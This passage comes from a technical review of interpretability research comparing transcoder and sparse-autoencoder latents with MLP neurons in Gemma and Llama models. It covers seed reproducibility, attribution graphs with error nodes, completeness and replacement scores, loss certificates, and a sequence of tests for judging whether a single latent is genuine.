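Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but on average they fire over ten times as often as other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neuron features account for more than half of all activations in late layers. With the stricter cut-off, that is true of 7 of the 13 transcoders when averaged over the late half of the model. The share rises in larger Gemma models, probably because the transcoders stay at 262,144 latents while the number of neurons grows.

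### Derivatives, seeds and starting weights

The paper offers three kinds of evidence that neuron features capture most of what a transcoder learns about the MLP.

The first uses Jacobian alignment. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment of about 0.3 stayed the same with only the neuron features and fell to about 0.05 with only the other latents. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.20 for the whole of this transcoder in this layer, so the exact level is uncertain.)

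This test can detect a feature that several neurons share, although it may seem to favour single neurons unfairly because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose ten active ReLU neurons each have a third of their squared length along the same feature, on both the input and output sides, and the rest along separate perpendicular directions. A latent for the shared feature has a cosine of only 0.58 with each neuron, so it doesn't count as a neuron feature. But it matches the Jacobian about 1.7 times as well as any one of the neurons does, because all ten neurons contribute to the feature's score. Single neurons score higher only if the feature makes up less than a ninth of each neuron's squared length. The low score for latents that aren't neuron features is therefore evidence against strongly shared features, but only weak evidence against features spread more thinly.

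Repeated training provides the second kind of evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that had 64 active latents per token and differed only in their random seed. They counted shared latents much as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs, with the same cut-off of 0.7. The percentages below are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared latents | Shared latents that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other latents that recur |
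|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Almost all neuron features recurred in the second run, but almost no other latents did. Making the transcoder 32 times wider only about doubled the number of shared latents, to roughly the number of units in the layer. In a pair of SAEs trained on the same layer's output, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of other latents.

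The third kind of evidence is how far training moved each latent from its random starting weights. In TopK transcoders with 262,144 latents, the encoders of neuron features ended up roughly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other encoders had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. That corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees, so the paper overstates the result when it says that these latents "barely move". But they did keep part of their starting direction, since an encoder unrelated to its starting direction would have a cosine close to zero in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

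Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the three kinds of evidence as independent, but the last two overlap. Suppose a latent keeps a cosine of 0.6 with its starting direction in each of two runs, and the rest of its direction is identical in both. The two encoders then have a cosine of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, so the latent doesn't count as shared even though both runs learned the same thing. Leftover starting weights also limit how closely an encoder can match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that, for this reason, their definition isn't robust.

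### JumpReLU transcoders behave differently

The evidence from seeds and starting weights is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, which make up most of the published collection. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 latents had about 13,000 neuron features, but 67,000 of its latents recurred with another seed, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not worked out what these latents are.

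In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, most of the latents that still fired had also rotated far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Only the dead latents, which never fired, were still spread over the whole range of similarities to their starting directions. So a TopK latent may stay near its random start because of the training method rather than because it has nothing to represent. The Jacobian evidence does hold for JumpReLU transcoders, since all six Gemma transcoders in that analysis use JumpReLU.

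### Starting from the neurons

If starting weights have such a lasting effect, a researcher can choose better ones. In neuron initialisation, each encoder starts as a neuron's effective encoder plus a little noise, and each decoder starts at zero. Training then proceeds as usual. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead latents.

It also stayed close to the neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and for decoders it rose from 12% to 93%. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine of 0.6 for both encoder and decoder, 69% of the latents in one such transcoder did not count as neuron features.

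These experiments also suggest that making latents resemble neurons does little to improve the transcoder's derivatives, even though neuron features account for most of the Jacobian alignment in an ordinary transcoder. With 32 active latents, neuron initialisation raised the alignment only from 0.225 to 0.238. Adding a loss term that pulls each latent towards a combination of four neurons turned 67% of the latents into neuron features, but raised the alignment only to 0.232.

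### Replacing an MLP with a few of its neurons

If neurons contain most of what matters, a researcher might skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons on each token. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction, the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on reconstruction. Without the correction, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, probably because the model rescales the MLP's output. The same pattern appeared in the other models.

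The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence itself, which the usual transcoder loss does not include. A fairer test would give the transcoders a similar correction. In attribution graphs, the result also depended on the transcoder. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma's published transcoders accounted for more of the influence on the output than neurons did, but the team's own TopK transcoders did not.

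Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as latents when judged only by the inputs that activated them most strongly. Given ten example texts for each of two units, a language model had to classify a new text as belonging to one or the other. Its accuracy was about the same for neurons and latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but fell noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range. Polysemanticity is thus partly a problem of weaker activations, and pruning removes many of these.

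### What single neurons miss

In early layers, transcoders have latents for common word pairs such as "social security", and these are the clearest examples of latents with no matching single neuron. Early layers also have fewer neuron features in general. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and their share usually fell further when the researchers kept only the most influential nodes. This agrees with earlier evidence that early layers use superposition more.

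Some combinations also appear in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples were all "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski could approximate the decoder of one of them as

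$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137},$$

where $n_{5039}$ is the output direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron and $n_{7405}$ that of the colour neuron. The combination had a cosine of 0.85 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. This looks like the kind of separation that transcoders are meant to provide. The researchers call it weak evidence, since it concerns one prompt, and the published Gemma transcoder had only neuron features at the same place. It also doesn't establish that later layers treat "red" as a single variable.

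In another experiment, smaller gated MLPs were trained to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The results show that an imitation can reproduce a neuron's effect without having a neuron with matching weights. An imitation with a quarter of the neurons had close counterparts for only about 9% of the original neurons, even with a lenient cut-off, but it reproduced the effect of another 7% without any close counterpart. One original neuron responds to opening brackets in parenthetical remarks. In the imitation, several punctuation neurons, including one for dashes, together fill this role, and each is only weakly aligned with the original.

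Even when an imitation had as many neurons as the original, it matched only 72.6% of the original's neurons at a cut-off of 0.7. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the imitation lacks a unit, and the same should apply to transcoders.

### Neurons for addition and line position

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison because other researchers have already located the relevant neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. These neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace, and their activations repeat as the numbers grow, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. This repetition fits the evidence that language models represent numbers on circles. Setting all 28 neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

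Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write into the same subspace. They found 87 among the 131,072 latents of the widest published transcoder they tested. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and their activations over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 usually resembled that neuron's. The other 24 matched less well, and only 10 of them fired on the addition prompts.

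| Latents whose contribution the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The researchers conclude that the 24 weaker latents are artefacts of incomplete training, but their results make this doubtful. If the 24 did nothing, removing all 87 latents should have the same effect as removing only the other 63, but accuracy falls by a further 45 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the model can add correctly without the weaker latents as long as it has the others. At least some of the weaker latents therefore write something the model can use, even if no single neuron matches them.

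When latents tile a curve, the tiling may not reflect how the network itself divides the curve. Language models represent a character's position in a line of text on such a curve. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight transcoder latents with the clearest preference for one position followed the response of a single neuron, so their tiling seems to come from the network. But with a looser definition of a preferred position, only 27 of 142 latents across all layers followed a single neuron.

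### Cross-layer latents

In the two published cross-layer transcoders mentioned earlier, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a latent resembled a neuron, the less it tended to write to later layers. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful.

This high correlation does not show whether a latent correctly represents a feature built up by several layers or skips a step, and a low one would not have shown it either. A latent that correctly represents such a feature should write to all of those layers, and it need not resemble any one neuron in the first. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would still have to cut the connection between the layers, as Lange and colleagues recommend.

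### Whether neurons are a fair standard

Neurons are a strong candidate for the reference because they apply the MLP's nonlinearities, and nobody has to train an approximation to find them. But a transcoder whose latents matched the neurons perfectly would also reproduce their polysemanticity, so researchers would gain nothing by training it. If the model uses superposition, some correct latents should also match no neuron. Researchers therefore need to make the comparison in a network where they know whether single neurons are the right units.

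The small language model from *Sparse Transformer* allows at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, which forces the neurons to specialise. Korznikov and colleagues had another language model describe 100 of these neurons, and the descriptions predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. Neurons scored 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 in one with the same width. The sparse model's circuits were also small. For 15 of 16 test prompts, at most 49 neurons, and typically 12, were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability.

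In this network a dictionary ought to recover the neurons, and transcoders came closer than SAEs. The transcoder's average cosine similarity with the neurons' directions was 0.709 on the output side but 0.564 on the input side. Across different sparsities and dictionary types, the output similarity ranged from 0.559 to 0.720 for transcoders and from 0.365 to 0.469 for SAEs.

These averages suggest that a cut-off of 0.7 on both sides is demanding. Single neurons are the right units here, at least by construction, and the transcoder has as many latents as there are neurons, yet the average best match on the input side is well below the cut-off. A latent in Gemma that fails the test could therefore still be an imprecise copy of a neuron. However, Gemma's transcoders are much wider, and 93% of the neurons in layer 22 had a latent with a closely matching decoder once the transcoder had 262,144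 latents.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs, which had eight times as many. They measured which sparse neurons tended to be active along with each dense one. Each sparse neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron to about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for words such as "again" and for expressions of time.

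The dense neurons' weights reflected these mixtures. Their average cosine similarity with a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights was about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled control. In the dense copy, a correct latent for an interpretable unit would therefore combine many neurons and fail the test for neuron features. A latent that matched a single neuron would be a poor guide to the interpretable units.

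An ordinary language model may not resemble either network. Gemma wasn't trained to imitate a sparser model, so its neurons may be less mixed than the dense copy's, but they certainly aren't as specialised as the sparse original's. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs and transcoders only on the sparse original. Training a transcoder on the dense copy would show whether the usual loss tends to produce latents that match the copy's 1,024 neurons or the 8,192 units those neurons jointly imitate.

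## Intervening on the model and examining what the dictionary leaves out

Researchers can't tell by comparing weights whether a latent with no matching neuron describes something the network computes, so they also intervene by changing something while the network runs and observing the result. What they learn depends on whether they change the dictionary, the network's activations or the network's parts.

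### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention stays inside the replacement model. The researcher sets a latent to zero or another value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The result is a prediction of what should happen if the dictionary is right. It is not yet evidence about the network, because the calculation doesn't use the original MLPs.

Steering changes the activations of the real network. The researcher adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction or subtracts the latent's current contribution. The network's own later layers then produce the output, so a change in the output shows that those layers respond to this direction. The causal editing used to compare SAEs with frozen decoders is a form of steering.

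Removal disables a part of the network that the latent supposedly describes, such as a group of neurons, by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour gets worse, the network normally depends on that part. For example, Llama's addition accuracy collapsed without 28 of its neurons.

The datapoint latent in Olah's absolute-value layer shows why the difference matters. On the repeated input $p$, the latent writes all three outputs at once, while the layer uses a separate neuron for each one. We can assume the transcoder's other latents are off at $p$.

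| Intervention at $p$ | First three outputs afterwards |
|---|---|
| Set the datapoint latent to zero in the transcoder | (0, 0, 0) |
| Subtract the latent's contribution from the layer's real output | (0, 0, 0) |
| Remove the layer's neuron for positive $x_1$ | (0, 1, 1) |

The top two results agree perfectly only because both interventions subtract the same vector, so their agreement does not confirm that the latent is a feature of the model. Removing any single neuron eliminates only one of the three outputs.

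Removal can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues point out that parts of the network that were inactive may respond to a change and dampen its effect, and that a mechanism can matter without being necessary if several work in parallel. A weak effect therefore doesn't prove that the removed part had no role. Since most neurons have several roles, a strong effect may also be unrelated to the variable in question. A sensible control is to remove other neurons that are equally active on the same text.

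### Why steering is weak evidence of normal use

Some of the effect of steering is simple arithmetic. Let $u_t$ be the output direction for token $t$, which the network multiplies with its last activation vector to get the token's score. If a researcher adds $\alpha d$ just before this step, the score changes by

$$\alpha\,(d \cdot u_t),$$

ignoring normalisation. This holds for any direction $d$, including one that the network never writes. In earlier layers the effect is harder to calculate, but the later layers still have to process whatever vector they receive. The result shows what they do with $d$, not whether anything in the network normally supplies it.

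Steering also doesn't test a latent's encoder, because it uses only the decoder direction. An absorbed "starts with S" latent has the right decoder direction, so it should steer spelling well even though it fails to fire on "short".

The strength of the intervention matters too, because an intervention well beyond the normal strength puts the network in a state it may never reach by itself. This makes it poorer evidence about what happens on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values, not just to zero, to change the output. When they added latents that were inactive on a prompt, they often used activations far above the usual range. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the sign of the group they labelled "say _A" had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5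 times its original strength had a visible one. They attribute this partly to the size of the group, which contained one latent, while "say D_" contained six. That is plausible, since the network may well carry the same information in other directions.

Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Picking the largest of several effects would make a random latent look more important too, so a fair control has to go through the same search.

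### How error nodes make one prompt exact

Anthropic's circuit tracing combines a replacement model with steering. The replacement model alone isn't accurate enough to explain the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about 50% of the time, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors compound across layers because each layer's latents read activations that already contain errors from earlier layers.

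Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original network, record the true output of every MLP, and add the difference between that output and the CLT's as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the corrected model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

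The match is guaranteed whatever the dictionary contains. If $f$ is the original MLP, $g$ its sparse approximation and $x_0$ the activation on this prompt, the corrected layer computes

$$\tilde{f}(x) = g(x) + \bigl[f(x_0) - g(x_0)\bigr].$$

At $x_0$ the corrected output equals $f(x_0)$, even if $g$ has no latents. But if the input changes by $\delta$, the output changes by $g(x_0 + \delta) - g(x_0)$, which depends only on $g$. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and diverges further away. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right value and slope at that point, while the constant correction guarantees only the value. For example, the datapoint latent needs no correction at $p$, but its slope there is still wrong.

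In an attribution graph, these constants appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs. They sometimes hide most of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for building these graphs, likewise warns that graphs dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms.

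Freezing attention makes the influence of one latent on the next linear, so the input to each latent is exactly the sum of its edges in the graph. But the graph then omits why attention moved information from one token to another. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, this answer traces back to a latent that fires on tokens after "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three latents that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role.

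The graphs also include only active latents. For example, Haiku's knowledge of a famous name suppresses its "can't answer" latents, and this is part of why the model answers, but the graph leaves those latents out. Researchers can include them only if they already suspect that they are involved.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, through paths of any length, is

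$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to the inputs of influential nodes.

Suppose a chain has three links, and every node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is only $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because only 51% of the output's influence traces back to the prompt. Replacement is therefore the stricter score, and it falls with every additional link.

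On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the scores were as follows:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of each node's inputs, so the CLT's large advantage in replacement could come mostly from its shorter paths. On another prompt, which asks for the country of Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. As a rough calculation, raising each share to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for per-layer transcoders, close to the actual replacement scores.

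Shorter paths are an improvement if the CLT has merged repetitions of one feature, but an artefact if it has skipped steps. The Copenhagen graphs may contain both. The per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduces to latents in layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. The CLT's graph does not show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the network really works this way. Skipped steps may even raise the replacement score, because they also shorten the paths.

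### Perturbing the graph and the network

Because the scores measure only coverage, Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism by changing latents in the real network. This takes care with a CLT, whose latents write to many layers. If they added a latent's contribution at each layer during the run, the change in layer 2 might already have altered layer 3, and adding the contribution there would count the effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers beforehand and holding them fixed, so the network responds only after the end of the range. Iterative patching, the default in *circuit-tracer*, also recalculates the latents inside the range. This includes more of the indirect effects but relies on the dictionary to calculate them.

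Part of any such test is certain to succeed. Suppose latent A has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, and a later latent B has encoder direction $e$. In the simplest case, the edge from A to B is $a\,(d \cdot e)$. Reversing the sign of A in the network changes B's input by $-2a\,(d \cdot e)$, which matches the graph exactly because both use the same two vectors. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced" to be confirmed when attention is frozen. If B should excite a further latent C, the effect of A on C is informative because it depends on how the network's real MLPs respond to the change.

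They ran three broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent's contribution in turn and measured the change in the model's output. A latent's influence in the graph predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output. They then compared one latent's influence on another with the actual effect of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is fairly high, but some of the correlation comes from direct edges, which had to agree with the measured effects. The comparison also ignores sign, so it doesn't test whether one latent excites or inhibits another as predicted.

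The third test compares the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The team froze attention in both models, made the same change to each, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. (For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.8 gives a squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.) The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the size of the changes could become completely wrong. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation factors cause much of the error in size.

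Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLPs better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. This agrees with the finding that the derivatives of larger transcoders align less well with the MLP's. Per-layer transcoders and the CLT had similar cosine similarities, so the CLT's shorter paths did not make its response to changes much more accurate.

These results support using the graphs to generate hypotheses about coarse mechanisms over a few layers. They don't validate each edge, and Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs make much finer predictions than the experiments test.

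### Are the errors unusually harmful?

Error nodes treat whatever the dictionary misses as an unexplained constant. Researchers have mostly studied this remainder in SAEs.

In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damages a model's predictions more than a random error of the same length does. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the network needs. However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared when Heimersheim and others, in follow-up work, used a more realistic random error that pointed along the difference between two real activations.

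To see why the choice matters, suppose activations vary in only 100 of 1,000 dimensions and later layers respond only to those 100. A completely random error has on average a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions, and the network ignores the rest. An error made up of missing features lies entirely within the 100 dimensions, so it will do more damage than a random error of the same size, even if the SAE misses features at random.

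*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports a similar result for ordinary SAEs, whose errors affected the output about as much as random errors with a realistic spread. For end-to-end SAEs, by contrast, which are trained to preserve the network's output, small movements along the error directions had little effect, but the effect rose sharply once the movement exceeded a length of about 50. Training apparently produced errors that have little effect at their usual size, although larger movements in the same directions still change the output.

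*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards various targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. This was around step 41 for both real activations and their SAE reconstructions, and around step 52 for random targets. The network therefore responds to reconstructions much as it does to real activations, with a small systematic difference.

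So Gurnee's result no longer shows that SAE errors are especially harmful for their size, though they can still be too large. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found that an error's effect also depends on the layer where it is introduced. They inserted SAE reconstructions into Llama 3 8B and tracked the effect through later layers. In layers 4 and 8, a modest initial difference grew severely within one or two layers, while in layers 24 to 30 the difference started small and barely grew. GPT-2 small showed no such strong pattern.

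Reconstruction scores can hide this damage. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that in the middle layers of increasingly large models, SAEs at a fixed sparsity could explain a larger share of the variance while harming the model's behaviour more, because the variance of the activations had grown. For example, an error of 1 with a variance of 10 leaves 10% unexplained, while an error of 3 with a variance of 60 leaves 5%. The log is weak evidence about how common this is, but the arithmetic applies to any dictionary.

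### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues tested how well the original activation predicts an SAE's error, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations. A linear probe predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. A linear map predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE.

An error that comes from missing features should be linearly predictable from the activation. If the activation is $f_1 a + f_2 b$, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular unit vectors, and the SAE has no latent for $b$, the error is $f_2 b$. A linear map can calculate this exactly by projecting the activation onto $b$. Suppose instead that the SAE has both latents, but its encoder activates the one for $a$ only when $f_1$ exceeds 0.5. The error is then $f_1 a$ below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear map can reproduce.

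Engels and colleagues split the SAE's error into a linear part, which may consist largely of features the SAE hasn't learned, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. If that trend continues, some error will remain at any width. The published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, postulates "introduced error" as part of the explanation.

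Other experiments support the split. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and had less interpretable latents, than one trained on the linear part. But both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. It also may not come entirely from the SAE, since a network may have dense or curved structure that a sparse sum of directions can't express, which could also leave a nonlinear remainder. A better search for the active latents reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, which suggests that simple encoder mistakes are not the main cause. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more.

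An error node in an attribution graph may therefore contain missing model features, mistakes by the dictionary, or both. The same regression would not separate them in a transcoder, because a missing latent there may be a nonlinear function of the MLP's input even if it is a good feature. A researcher would have to predict the error from the MLP's true output instead.

Newer work has added more about how much the errors matter than about what they consist of. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still calls them "poorly understood" and notes the lack of measures for their effect on generated text.

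### A certificate for outputs

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a formal test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive ability. They insert the SAE's reconstruction at one layer, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

$$R(M) \le R(P) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's loss on new text, and $R(P)$ is the loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to a fixed pool of latents, which the team takes from separate calibration text. $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss due to the SAE, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Because the team estimates these quantities from a finite sample, it adds a margin so that the limit holds with a chosen probability.

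The guarantee requires independent samples from the kind of text it is meant to cover. The network, the SAE and the pool must all be fixed before the evaluation. The loss must also be bounded, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

They count a certificate as informative if the limit is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama 3 8B. The model's own loss was 5.29 bits. These are some of the results, with the limit for an unlimited number of samples:

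| Layer | Loss with SAE (bits) | Change in loss (bits) | Upper limit (bits) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Layer 20 gets an informative certificate even though the model with the SAE agrees with the original on little more than a third of tokens. This can happen because the damage enters the bound twice, once in $R(P)$ and again in $\epsilon$, so the limit is roughly the model's own loss plus twice the damage. With a pool that covers almost every input, an SAE can add up to about $(16.97 - 5.29)/2 = 5.8$ bits of loss and still pass. That would divide the smoothed probability of the right token by more than 50 on a typical token. The size of the limit is therefore more useful than whether an SAE passes.

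The same test data can bound the model's loss more tightly without any SAE, so the certificate's use is to compare SAEs, or places to insert them. Even in those comparisons, some of the damage may come from the TopK rule that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal impose on SAEs that other teams trained.

The certificate covers only outputs, and the paper states that it doesn't address the causal role or meaning of individual latents. Absorption, for instance, can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so it may not affect the limit. In another experiment, the team used one fixed permutation to reassign all activations to different latents, and the loss rose sharply. This shows that the decoder directions matter for the reconstruction, but as the team notes, the same change would also sharply raise the loss for a dictionary of uninterpretable directions.

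### Testing one suspicious latent

Suppose a transcoder has a latent that fires on a common cookie notice and raises the score of "accept". The latent may describe a phrase that the network itself treats as a unit, or the transcoder may have memorised the notice. Steering would probably succeed in both cases, so a better first test is to change the input and compare the transcoder with the real MLP, which takes only a few extra runs.

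| Test, in order | Outcome | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alter part of the notice | The MLP and transcoder respond differently | The transcoder's account of this step is correct | The latent is a useful detector of the notice |
| | They respond alike | The transcoder simply memorised the whole notice, within the range tested | The latent mixes several variables |
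| 2. Subtract the latent's usual contribution | No more effect than with random latents | This contribution matters much by itself here | Other latents carry the same information |
| | A larger effect | Later layers ignore the direction | Only part of the direction matters |
| 3. Remove the neurons that write the direction | "Accept" loses its lead | The direction matters only when a researcher adds it | The neurons matter for another reason |
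| | Little changes | These neurons are necessary here | Other neurons compensate |
| 4. Retrain with fewer copies and another seed | The latent returns | It depends on one seed or on heavy repetition | The sparsity target distorts it each time |
| | It disappears | It is robust to these changes | It is a real but rare feature |

For the first test, suppose the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output almost perfectly on the original notice, and the latent contributes 10 units along its decoder direction. The researcher then changes one word. If the transcoder's output along that direction falls by 10 but the MLP's falls by only 3, the transcoder's response is all-or-nothing where the MLP's is built from parts. The comparison should use the whole transcoder, because another latent may supply the same contribution after the change. Unfamiliar wording can increase the error for unrelated reasons,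 so the researcher should make similar changes to text on which the latent is inactive. Several small changes to the activation itself, as in Jacobian matching, would show whether the disagreement begins close to the original input.

If the transcoder passes, the second test is whether the rest of the network uses the latent's output. The researcher subtracts the latent's contribution at its ordinary strength and compares the effect with that of subtracting equally long vectors written by random latents. The researcher can also split the decoder direction into components to see which one matters, as Chanin and colleagues did when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent for "short".

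The third test needs the neurons that supply the direction. Apart from constants, the MLP's output along the decoder direction $d$ is

$$d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k a_k\,(w_k \cdot d),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ its output direction. If three neurons supply 8 of the 10 units, the researcher can set them to their average values and check whether "accept" loses its lead. Removing three other neurons with similar activations provides the control. If thousands of neurons supply a little each, this test can't decide the matter, because a feature in superposition and an arbitrary mixture would look the same.

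Retraining the transcoder comes last because it takes the most compute. The researcher should reduce the number of copies of the notice rather than delete it, since a transcoder trained without the notice gets no training signal to form a latent for it, even if the network has memorised it. Changing the seed separately from the data shows which of the two made the latent disappear.

The order changes a little for other dictionaries. With an SAE, the researcher starts by subtracting the latent's contribution, because an SAE doesn't imitate a layer's computation and so has no response to compare. For a CLT latent that writes to distant layers, the researcher should hide the earlier layer's output from the later one before searching for neurons. If a crosscoder assigns a latent to one model only, latent scaling comes first, because it needs only a regression on activations the researcher already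 has.
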